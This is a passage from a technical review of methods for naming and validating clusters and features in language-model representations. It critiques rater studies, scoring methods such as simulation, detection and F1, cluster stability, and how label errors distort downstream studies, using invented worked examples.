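- *Examples.* One pairs the tokens "returnBuffer" and "concatBuffer" with the label "Buffer Manipulation", some tags and a short description.
- *Rules.* One rule fixes the label of "(" as "Opening Parenthesis".

With this prompt, 95.8% of the labels were acceptable. GPT-4o's syntactic label beat the students' label in 38.4% of cases, and its semantic tags beat theirs in 83.2%.

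The main text attributes the 95.8% figure to "human annotators", but the appendix describes a single expert who filled in the questionnaire. Agreement between raters therefore can't be measured, and the figure depends on how strict that expert was. Mousi's raters disagreed about the accuracy of more than a third of the names, so a second expert could have given quite a different figure.

The expert could also tell from the questionnaire which labels were supposed to have improved. One question reads "Has prompt engineering made V1 unacceptable label acceptable?" and the others name GPT-4o.

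The 38.4% is hard to interpret because the expert could also answer "same", and Sharma and colleagues don't break down the other 61.6% into ties and losses. For the semantic tags, the expert was to answer yes only if at least three of GPT-4o's tags were very good and better than the human ones. The prompt required GPT-4o to give three to five tags per cluster, so a student who had written one good tag could hardly be judged better.

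It's also unclear how much each change to the prompt helped, because the study gives no acceptance rate for the early prompts and the final prompt combines context, examples and rules. The "<" and cricket-score examples are good evidence that context helps, but they don't show by how much. Sharma and colleagues refined the prompt by studying its errors, so if the expert judged some of the same clusters, the 95.8% would be too optimistic for new ones.

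### From 1,724 labels to 43 tags

Another drawback of free-form labels is that a model can describe the same thing in many ways. Sharma and colleagues reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 standard tags by filtering them manually and counting how often each occurred. Researchers can then find all clusters of one kind, as they can with BCN's shared list, but they lose any distinction finer than the tags.

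Sharma and colleagues also report that the 25 most frequent tags cover most clusters in all three code models, which they take as a sign that the models have converged on the same concepts. Much of this overlap would occur anyway, because the labels were reduced to only 43 tags. A fairer comparison would count how often the three models share the original labels, or measure how much overlap remains after shuffling the tags among clusters.

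The paper mostly names GPT-4o as the labeler, but its settings section names Gemini 2.0 Flash, used with a dictionary of semantic labels. Perhaps GPT-4o wrote the free-form labels and Gemini assigned the standard tags. If so, the expert's 95.8% figure doesn't measure the tags in the finished dataset.

In a second study, three researchers judged whether clusters help explain how a model recognizes a programming language. They saw the token that most influenced the prediction, a word cloud of its cluster and a language model's explanation. The token alone was enough in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in 48.6%. Agreement between the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.58 and 0.53 respectively. But the prompt for the explanation named the programming language, so the researchers may have found some clusters helpful because the explanation connected them to a known answer.

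### Blind ratings with wrong names mixed in

A stricter design would hide from raters whether a person or a language model wrote each name. It would also mix in distractors, which are names that don't belong to the cluster.

Hiding the source of each name addresses the problem that the formats created in Mousi's comparison. The distractors show whether raters also accept wrong names. If raters accept 90% of the real names and 10% of the distractors, they can tell right names from wrong ones, but if they accept 80% of the distractors, most of the 90% reflects leniency. Neither Mousi's 90.7% nor Sharma's 95.8% has a distractor baseline.

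The difficulty of the distractors also matters. For a cluster of ice hockey terms, almost anyone would reject "weather", but rejecting "rugby terms" requires a closer look, and "sport" isn't wrong, only broader. The image study by Laina and colleagues found that wrong answers were much harder to reject when they came from a similar cluster. The best distractor for a BCN cluster would probably be the name of its sibling in the tree.

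Guide Labs, an AI company, had people assess the concept library behind *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, but results from that library don't automatically apply to activation clusters. The company built the library by merging hundreds of millions of short tags that describe documents into more than 33,000 concepts. A group of tags such as "ice hockey", "NHL" and "hockey league" is easier to name than a cluster of surnames, because the tags nearly contain the name, while someone has to work out what the surnames have in common. The library's names also apply to stretches of text instead of single tokens. Guide Labs was testing its own library, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

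### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a rule for deciding when a model may replace a person, which ratings alone do not provide. The test requires at least three human annotators and a sample of 50 to 100 items that they and the model have all labelled. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people.

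Suppose annotator A names a cluster "sport", while annotators B and C and the model all name it "ice hockey". If A is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators and A matches neither, so the model's name is closer to theirs. If B is left out, the model and B both match C but not A, so they tie. A similarity score can replace the exact match when names can partly match.

For each person j, the test uses two shares:

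ρ(model) = share of items on which the model is at least as close as person j

ρ(person) = share of items on which person j is at least as close as the model

A tie counts towards both. The model "wins" against person j if ρ(model) is significantly larger than ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model, and researchers choose its value. To calculate the test statistic, score each item as 1 if the person is closer, −1 if the model is closer and 0 for a tie. Then

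t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the average score, s its standard deviation and n the number of items. A strongly negative t favours the model. Here is an invented example with 100 clusters and ε = 0.1:

| Person left out | Model closer | Person closer | Tie | ρ(model) | ρ(person) | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 68 | 0.88 | 0.80 | −3.20 | 0.001 |
| B | 18 | 16 | 66 | 0.84 | 0.82 | −2.05 | 0.022 |
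| C | 12 | 20 | 68 | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.36 | 0.36 |

For B, the average score is (16 − 18) / 100 = −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.586, so t = (−0.02 − 0.1) / 0.0586 = −2.05.

The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. At the usual 5% level, it would win against A and B and pass. But running several tests makes false wins more likely, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. With three people, the second-smallest p-value must then be at most 0.018. B's is 0.022, so the model wins only against A and fails.

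The choice of ε matters just as much. With ε = 0, the model wouldn't win against anyone, not even A. With a large ε, the model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Researchers should therefore fix ε before they see the results.

Calderon and colleagues compare models by averaging ρ(model) over all the annotators, which gives 0.84 in the example. This average is the probability that the model's label matches the other annotators' labels at least as closely as a randomly chosen annotator's label does.

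They tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. That is encouraging, but when researchers try many combinations, the best one may pass partly by luck, so it should have to pass again on fresh items. Adding examples to the prompt generally helped, which fits Sharma and colleagues' approach. Having the model reason step by step or combining several answers did not help as much.

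The basic test can go wrong when one answer dominates, as with BCN's question of whether a cluster is meaningful. Suppose three annotators judge 100 clusters. All three reject 6 clusters, each annotator rejects another 6 that the other two accept, and all three accept the remaining 76. A program that ignores the words in the clusters and always answers "meaningful" agrees with B and C more than annotator A does on the 6 clusters that only A rejected, less on the 6 that everyone rejected, and equally on the rest. The average score is 0, and with ε = 0.1, t is −2.87. The results for B and C are the same, so the program wins against all three annotators. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which this question would need.

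The test also uses the annotators' labels as the standard. If BCN's annotators all chose "land animal" for a cluster of birds because of the shared list, a model that wrote "birds" would score worse than they did. A pass would show that a model can serve as one more annotator, mistakes included. A model that names clusters better than people do could fail.

The published ratings can't be used for this test. Mousi's three raters judged finished names instead of writing their own. Sharma's study had only one expert, a case for which Calderon and colleagues offer another modified version of the test. BCN's raw annotations look more promising, if they record the name each annotator chose. A researcher could then have a current model name the same clusters and score partial matches by comparing the levels of the labels.

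### Labels as hypotheses

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (October 2026) keeps cluster names out of both the clustering and the score that compares layers and models, so a wrong name can't affect either. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, writes the names. For each cluster, it receives up to 20 frequent tokens, four pieces of context and the ten words that the studied model most often predicts next.

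The naming prompt varies with layer depth. For early layers, it describes the predicted words as a secondary signal, while for late layers it tells the labeler to "weight them heavily". This may be sensible, but names could change from early to late layers even if the clusters stayed the same, so comparing names across layers would partly measure the change in the prompt.

The paper avoids this problem when it classifies clusters as semantic, syntactic or mixed, because it uses a separate prompt that leaves out the cluster's name, the model and the layer. The labeler classified 45.1% of 9,398 clusters in Llama 3.1 as syntactic, and 53.2% of 11,496 clusters in Qwen3.

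ChatGPT, by contrast, gave 85.5% of BCN's clusters a semantic name. The clusters and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but such a gap would be expected if a labeler finds grammar more often when the prompt lists it as an option.

The labeler could also answer "unclear", but the three other categories add up to almost exactly 100% in both models. By contrast, BCN's annotators rejected 13% of their clusters. The method in *Beyond Linear Concepts* leaves stray tokens unclustered, so its clusters may be more coherent than BCN's. A language model may also nearly always find a category, as ChatGPT nearly always found a name. Giving the labeler random groups of tokens would help tell these explanations apart.

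These percentages depend entirely on the labeler's answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so the labels serve here as evidence, not just as hypotheses. The researchers use the names as evidence in one other place, a comparison of two training stages of the same model. They matched clusters between the stages by their tokens, and one of the closest matches at layer 15 pairs "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols". They interpret such mismatches as a sign that training changed the concepts at that layer. A naming error in either cluster would produce the same mismatch, and reading the tokens in both clusters would show which explanation is right.

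## Testing a label on unseen examples, other data and repeated runs

A name can fit every word the labeler sees and still describe the cluster badly. Labelers usually see only some of the members, such as the most frequent words or the passages with the strongest activations, and these may share something that the other members lack. Labelers also see few words from outside the cluster, so they can't tell whether the name fits those equally well. To test a name, researchers use it to predict which new tokens belong to the cluster, then count the mistakes.

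### Too narrow or too broad

Suppose a cluster has the name "German names". Let L be the tokens in a new text that fit the name and M the tokens that belong to the cluster. Then

precision = |L ∩ M| / |L|

recall = |L ∩ M| / |M|

A name that is too broad has low precision, because it also fits many tokens outside the cluster. A name that is too narrow has low recall, because many members don't fit it. F1 combines the two:

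F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here are three invented clusters, all named "German names", each with 200 members in its own new text:

| Actual members | German names in the cluster | German names in the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Dutch and Danish surnames | 120 | 130 | 92% | 60% | 0.73 |
| First names of German footballers | 200 | 800 | 25% | 100% | 0.40 |
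| First names of footballers from several countries | 120 | 480 | 25% | 60% | 0.35 |

The name is too narrow for the first cluster and too broad for the second. It is both for the third, because it excludes the foreign players and includes German politicians.

The second row resembles BERT's cluster of German footballers' first names, which has four labels in BCN. Each label is too broad on its own, so a researcher who searches BCN by a single label misses most of what the annotators recorded about the cluster.

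Low precision is easy to miss in such a dataset. In the second row, all 200 tokens in the entry are German names, so someone who reads the entry finds no mistakes. But a researcher who treats the tokens outside the entry as non-German will be wrong about 600 of them, which are also German names. The alignment rule also measures only recall in this sense, because it divides by the size of the cluster. A cluster of 200 adverbs therefore passes as "adverb" even if there are thousands of adverbs outside it.

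### Predicting activation strength

Most methods for scoring names come from work on single neurons or on the features of sparse autoencoders, which give each token a number instead of putting it in a group. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then received only an explanation and some passages, and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. This is simulation scoring. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted strengths s and the actual strengths a:

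r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

where s̄ and ā are the averages. Suppose the actual strengths on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the explanation missed one of the two tokens that activate the neuron. Strong activations dominate the score, so a name that fits only the strongest examples can do very well.

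The choice of passages can also hide an explanation that is too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. Bills and colleagues computed their score from ten passages, five with top activations and five drawn at random, and the mistake can show only if "2001" appears in a random one. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the faulty explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

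Simulation doesn't transfer directly to clusters, because a token is either in a cluster or not. Researchers could have the judge predict a token's distance from the cluster mean, but a name like "ice hockey terms" doesn't describe distances.

### Picking out members

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue for yes/no predictions even for features. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly all text, with fewer than 0.01% of contexts activating it, so telling active from inactive contexts matters more than predicting exact strengths. In their detection test, a language model acts as judge. It gets the label and a mix of passages, and picks those that it expects to activate the feature. A simple score is

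detection accuracy = (members accepted + non-members rejected) / passages judged

Fuzzing, a variant of detection, marks individual tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. A label can do well on detection by describing the right kind of passage, even if it doesn't identify the token. If it names the token but misses the context, it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially when the token is common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

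Fuzzing is a closer match for BCN than detection because BCN's labels belong to single tokens. Some of these labels would make no sense in a detection test. For example, a judge given the label "first word" would have to accept every sentence, because every sentence has a first word.

Paulo and colleagues also introduce two scores that need no written answer from a judge. Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict a passage:

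information value = log p(passage | label) − log p(passage | dummy label)

Surprisal scoring gives each passage a value that should be higher if the passage activates the feature. Embedding scoring turns the label and the passages into vectors and ranks the passages by their similarity to the label. Both scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Surprisal correlates least with the other scores, and Paulo and colleagues think their version could be improved.

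Detection scores depend heavily on the proportion of cluster members in the test. Suppose a judge with the label "German names" accepts 90% of a cluster's members and 10% of other tokens. In a test with 50 of each, it accepts 45 members and 5 non-members, so precision is 90%. But if only one token in 1,000 belongs to the cluster, 100,000 tokens of ordinary text contain 100 members. The judge accepts 90 of them along with 9,990 non-members, so precision is under 1%. A balanced test is fine for comparing two labels for the same cluster, but it doesn't show how well either would work as a search term.

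As with distractor names, the test is harder if the non-members come from the sibling cluster instead of being random tokens from the news.

The examples given to the labeler affect whether a label is too narrow or too broad. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the labeler and gave it 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. When all 40 came from the strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. When equal numbers came from each tenth of the activation range, some labels were too broad to mean much. Random sampling from a wider range covered more kinds of context, sometimes at the expense of the strongest activations.

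Newer methods try to improve the labels. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free text with descriptions in a structured language. These are as accurate as ordinary descriptions but shorter and more consistent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an agent propose several competing explanations and write prompts to test them. They report better explanations than a model gives in a single attempt. But if the agent revises its explanations using the same measures that later grade them, some of the gain could disappear on fresh examples.

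All these results concern neurons or features, so the scores aren't evidence about cluster names. But the tests need only members and non-members, so most would work for clusters. A researcher who can't decide between "German names" and "first names of German footballers" could write a sentence about a German politician, run it through BERT and see which cluster BCN's classifier assigns the politician's name to.

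### False positives and false negatives in 300 explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best explanations from the GPT-2 XL project. They drew them at random from the explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had.

To measure precision, one study had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence containing each, then checked whether the neuron activated. To measure recall, it searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit the explanation. A manual check found over 95% of the sentences valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which language models can't easily detect, so a simple program handled those cases.

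Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. One neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations contain real information. But on average, half of the tokens that activate a neuron don't fit its explanation.

The simulation score didn't help to find the better explanations, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation, so the score may still separate good explanations from terrible ones. But a very high score doesn't guarantee a high F1.

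Huang and colleagues then combined several neurons with similar explanations, using a small classifier trained to recognize the concept:

| Neurons combined | F1, neurons chosen by explanation | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, randomly chosen ones do almost as well as selected ones. Huang and colleagues take the shrinking gap as a sign that they had already included most of the relevant neurons. The gap also suggests that a trained classifier can find a concept in almost any large enough set of numbers. BCN's classifier uses 768 numbers, so its ability to recognize a cluster is weak evidence that the cluster's name is right.

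In the second half of the study, Huang and colleagues tested whether the model uses what a neuron appears to represent, since a neuron may activate on years without contributing to any answer about years. They chose tasks that the model solves perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2000 is". They recorded the neuron's value while the model processed a different prompt, such as one with "college" in place of the year, and inserted that value into the original run. If the neuron carries the concept, the model should behave as it does for the other prompt. They found little or no such effect.

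This test is severe for single neurons, because a model can spread a concept over many of them. To test a cluster's label, a researcher could replace a token's whole vector with one from another cluster. The swap would surely change the output, but it would also change everything else the vector contains, so the researcher would learn little about the named property.

The precision test would be easy to repeat for BCN. A current language model could list German first names, and BCN's classifier could assign them to clusters. However, the model would probably list common names, while the original clusters seem to consist mostly of rare words. The test would need both common and rare names, or a label might score badly even though it fits the rare words.

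### Matching known concepts to their best cluster

Where people have already marked a concept in the data, researchers can look for the cluster that fits it best. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, did this with photographs and texts. They ran K-means with 1,000 clusters on the token vectors, where a token of a photograph is a small patch. For each concept c, they then chose the cluster j with the highest F1 on a validation set:

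best cluster for c = argmaxⱼ F1(c, j)

The table compares these clusters with directions trained on labelled examples of each concept. All figures are F1 scores for Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a language and image model, on separate test data.

| Data | Best K-means cluster | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 0.730 | 0.827 |
| Pascal (photographs of objects and their parts) | 0.798 | 0.823 |
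| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in online comments) | 0.387 | 0.449 |
| iSarcasm (sarcasm in tweets) | 0.754 | 0.918 |

On three of these datasets, the clusters come within about 0.06 of the trained directions. This is good evidence that clustering without labels can find a group near many human concepts, but much weaker evidence about the clusters in general.

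The study uses 29 COCO concepts, so at most 29 of the 1,000 clusters in a layer can affect the score, and the rest could be meaningless without lowering it. Goldberg and colleagues also chose the layer for each concept from nine depths, so each concept had about 9,000 candidate clusters. An annotator for BCN does the reverse, starting with a cluster and looking for a name. To estimate how often that works, researchers would have to find the best concept for every cluster and average the scores.

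Picking the highest-scoring of many clusters also tends to overstate its F1, because the top score is partly due to chance. Suppose 1,000 clusters all have a true F1 of 0.40 for some concept, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.05. The highest score would then be about 0.56. Goldberg and colleagues guard against this by reporting F1 on new data, where the chosen cluster would score about 0.40. Separate test data doesn't make the method unsupervised, because human labels were still used to match clusters to concepts.

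A program that always answers yes can still get a fairly high F1. If half of all photographs contain a person, for example, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The averages in the table give more weight to common concepts, for which always answering yes works best. Goldberg and colleagues include this baseline for reference.

The scores also apply to whole photographs and texts rather than to individual patches or words. A photograph counts as containing "dog" if the patch most similar to the cluster's centre passes a threshold, even if that patch belongs to another cluster. Using the average similarity over all patches instead of the maximum lowers F1 for the COCO clusters from 0.730 to 0.605. Much of a concept's region may not resemble the centre at all, so a good score wouldn't justify labelling every patch the way BCN labels every word.

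### One direction in four collections of text

Even a careful test can mislead if all the text comes from one source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people pulling out documents or business cards. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have called it a neuron for song titles.

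The study used 624,712 sentences from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and the novels. BERT turned each sentence into one vector, taken from a special token at the start of the sentence. The researchers ranked the sentences in each collection by their value on a neuron, or by how far they lay along a random direction in the vector space. Two annotators looked for a pattern in ten sentences at a time. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether each ten were top-ranked or random.

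| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | One did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so finding a pattern is not evidence that the model has a special unit for it. Across the four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

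The paper describes the first row as 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate collections also add up to 25. The 25 therefore seem to be sets of sentences, not neurons examined in all four collections, and it is unclear how many neurons the average of 2.5 is based on. Some of the variation may also come from the choice of sentences or from the annotators, one of whom found 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6. A useful control would split one collection in half and compare a neuron's patterns in the two halves.

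BCN's annotation lacks a control like these random sentences. An average annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, and at least one of the two did so in about half. If BCN's annotators were equally lenient, they would judge roughly a third to a half of random clusters meaningful, well below the 87% of BCN's clusters that they called meaningful. The comparison is rough because sets of ten sentences differ from clusters of words.

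Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to BERT's geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region in each collection. Neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other, which produces a convincing pattern each time. They also found some meanings that hold more widely. They divided the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words in a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. By chance, the figures would be 1.7% and almost zero. Many of the words with the most such links were very common, like "can", "is" and "that".

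A later paper, *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), summarizes the result more strongly, describing the concepts found in different datasets as "entirely unrelated". This overlooks the widely shared ones. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own findings may escape the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one specific next word, and the strongest examples for each neuron come from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied text collection. The paper concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Using two sources is a modest safeguard. A stronger test would be to write the label from one source and score it on the other.

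This problem should affect clusters less than directions, because a direction runs through the whole space while a cluster covers one region. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention concepts that exist only as local groups. A name for a cluster of news words can therefore be right for news text even if no similar pattern appears elsewhere.

BCN's labels may be wrong on text unlike the 2018 news its clusters come from. Its classifier can assign labels with high confidence even to tokens far from every cluster, which may include words from novels or medical reports. Anyone who applies the classifier to a new kind of text should first check a sample of its labels by hand.

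The corpus also affects which groups researchers can name. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a large sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, and on average 15% of the features in a layer never activated. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the figure was 1%.

### Clustering again after a small change

If a slightly different input produces quite different clusters, the names may describe one run of the algorithm more than they describe the model. Sharma and colleagues measured this for models of program code. They edited programs in ways meant to preserve what the code does, such as renaming variables, then clustered the tokens again and compared the two sets of clusters.

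Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the two runs first have to be matched. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each old cluster c with one new cluster c′ so that the total overlap is as large as possible. The Cluster Sensitivity Index, or CSI, is then

CSI = 1 − (1/K) Σ |cᵢ ∩ c′ᵢ| / |cᵢ ∪ c′ᵢ|

where c′ᵢ is the partner of cᵢ and K is the number of clusters. CSI is 0 if every cluster stays the same and approaches 1 if nothing overlaps.

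| Change to the code | CSI | Members kept, if paired clusters are equally large |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing names with standard ones | 0.000 | 100% |
| Negating true/false conditions | 0.232 | 87% |
| Renaming variables and other identifiers | 0.325 | 81% |
| Minimal change of upper and lower case | 0.334 | 80% |
| Inserting statements that do nothing | 0.416 | 74% |
| Reordering statements | 0.469 | 69% |

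The percentages in the last column are calculated from the overlaps and do not appear in the paper. If two clusters of the same size share a fraction f of their members, their overlap is f / (2 − f), which can be solved for f.

Sharma and colleagues report an average CSI of 0.288 across 14 rows and describe the clusters as stable. But three of those rows are versions of the model with extra training. The other 11 are edits to the code, and they average 0.312. One of these edits has a CSI of exactly zero, so no token changed cluster, perhaps because the edit left the test programs unchanged. Without it, the average is 0.343, and roughly a fifth of a typical cluster's members move.

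Some of this movement may not come from the edits. K-means depends on its starting centres, and the paper reports no CSI for clustering the same unedited code twice. Changing case, a minimal edit, disturbs the clusters as much as renaming does, as would be expected if part of the index came from the algorithm. That part is unlikely to exceed 0.232, the value for negated conditions, unless it varies a lot between runs. Inserted statements also add tokens that were not in any old cluster. If 20 new tokens join a cluster of 100 and none leave, the overlap still drops to 0.83.

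The average can also hide large differences between clusters. An average overlap of 0.67 could mean that every cluster changes moderately, or that half stay intact while the rest have an overlap of only a third. A dataset could include the overlap for each cluster and leave out the least stable clusters.

CSI measures cluster membership, but a change in membership doesn't always change the best name. A cluster named "variable names" could swap half its members for other variable names and keep its name. But if a cluster of percentages and sums of money lost the sums of money, its best name would change from "decimals" to "percentages".

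The index is also hard to use when the number of clusters changes. Suppose a cluster of 100 percentages and a cluster of 100 sums of money merge. The new cluster can be matched to only one of the old ones. If it is matched to the percentages, their overlap is 0.5 and the money cluster has no match. The index would therefore indicate a large change, even though all the percentages are still grouped together. A better measure here is the share of each old cluster that stays together in a new one, which is 100% for both.

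Goldberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which concept representations varied with the random seed and the choice of examples. This finding doesn't show whether a person or a language model would give the clusters the same names again.

Researchers could test whether names depend on the random seed by clustering the same tokens with two seeds, pairing the clusters and having a labeler name both sets without knowing the pairs. The labeler would also name one set twice, because free-text names can vary even when the cluster doesn't. Suppose the names match for 85% of clusters when the labeler repeats the same set, and for 65% across the two seeds. Of the 35% that don't match across seeds, 15 percentage points would then come from the labeler and 20 from the clustering. The same design works for two values of K or two collections of news, as long as both runs share a set of tokens for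 pairing the clusters.

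## What label errors do to studies that use the labels

A token from a dataset like BCN reliably has the right label only if its cluster has the right name and the token belongs in that cluster. Suppose 90% of tokens are in correctly named clusters and 90% belong in their assigned cluster. If the two kinds of error are independent, 81% of the labels are correct (0.9 × 0.9) and nearly one in five is wrong.

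| Correct names | Correct assignments | Correct labels, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| 67% | 75% | 50% | 42% | 67% |

The last row combines the share of ChatGPT's names that raters found accurate with the precision of BCN's classifier before its threshold. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any published dataset.

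Naming errors and assignment errors probably tend to occur in the same clusters, because a cluster that mixes foods with plants is harder to name than a cluster of months, and its border is harder for a classifier to learn. If half of the clusters have no errors and the other half have 80% correct names and 80% correct assignments, both averages are 90%, but 82% of the labels are correct instead of the 81% found by multiplying the averages. Multiplying also slightly underestimates accuracy because some tokens in the wrong cluster still get the right label.

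Researchers also need to measure the accuracy of names by token, not by cluster. BCN's largest entry contains 75,166 adverbs. If only that entry were misnamed, 99.5% of the about 200 names would be correct, but only 92.5% of the tokens would be correctly named.

### Accuracy measured against wrong labels

Many studies train a classifier on such labels and test it on other labels from the same source. Take a yes/no question, such as whether a number is a sum of money. Let a be the classifier's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels in the test data. The classifier agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer:

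measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.2, this is 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77.

| True accuracy | No wrong labels | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% | 62% |

A measured accuracy of 77% can therefore come from an excellent classifier tested on bad labels or from a mediocre one tested on good labels. Someone who knows e can recover the true accuracy:

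a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

But if e is really 0.2 and a researcher assumes 0.1, the formula gives 84% instead of 95%.

The calculation assumes that there are only two answers and that the classifier is equally accurate on tokens with right and wrong labels. With more than two answers, the classifier and the label can be wrong in different ways, so the measured accuracy in the example falls to between 76% and 77%. The second assumption matters more, because a classifier trained on labels from the same source can learn their mistakes, which makes its measured accuracy too high instead of too low.

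### One wrong name and thousands of wrong labels

Most theory about label noise assumes that each label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. But a naming error gives every token in the cluster the same wrong label.

Suppose 10,000 tokens are split into ten equal clusters, and 2,000 of their yes/no labels are wrong. A classifier learns the most common label in each cluster and applies it to new tokens.

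| | Errors scattered at random | Two clusters with wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels per cluster | About 200 of 1,000 | All 1,000 in two clusters, none in the others |
| True accuracy of the classifier | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy measured against similar labels | 80% | 100% |

More data helps a classifier overcome scattered errors, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. But it doesn't help with naming errors if it comes from the same source, because the two wrongly named clusters contain no correct labels to learn from. The test doesn't reveal naming errors either. If BCN labels a cluster of birds "land animal", a classifier can recognize the cluster's members almost perfectly without having learned what a land animal is.

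Recent benchmarks include unevenly spread label noise. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) concentrates wrong labels in minority subgroups, at rates of up to 60%, and leaves the other groups untouched. The paper calls this a previously overlooked challenge. In a yes/no task, a rate above 50% makes the wrong answer the more common label in the group. A BCN cluster with an entirely wrong name would have an error rate of 100%.

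*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) makes inputs such as images gradually harder to recognize, so that errors depend on how ambiguous each example is. Assignment errors probably depend on ambiguity too. A "2.4" with no currency or percent sign nearby is more likely to end up in the wrong cluster than the "2.4" in "2.4 million dollars".

### How much evidence a million tokens contain

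Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, because members of a household tend to give similar answers. They correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the total number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would contain as much information.

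BCN has 997,195 tokens from 279 annotated clusters, or an average of 3,574 per cluster. (The true average is higher because the annotators rejected 36 of the clusters.)

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 997,195 |
| 0.01 | 37 | about 27,000 |
| 0.1 | 358 | about 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 1,788 | about 560 |
| 1 | 3,574 | 279 |

If each name fits either all of its cluster or none of it, ρ is 1 for naming errors, and the million tokens provide no more evidence than the 279 clusters about how reliably the annotators name clusters. If names often fit only part of a cluster, ρ is lower. It is probably much lower for assignment errors, so the extra tokens provide more evidence about those errors.

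The formula also assumes clusters of equal size, but the 24 largest entries in Dalvi and colleagues' statistics hold about half of all tokens. Allowing for the unequal sizes, with ρ still at 1, reduces the effective sample size to about 58. If each name has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the size of its entry, the share of tokens with a wrong name could easily be between 2% and 18%, depending on which names are wrong.

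The confidence interval for the share of meaningful clusters should likewise use clusters as its sample. For 243 of 279, the Wilson interval is

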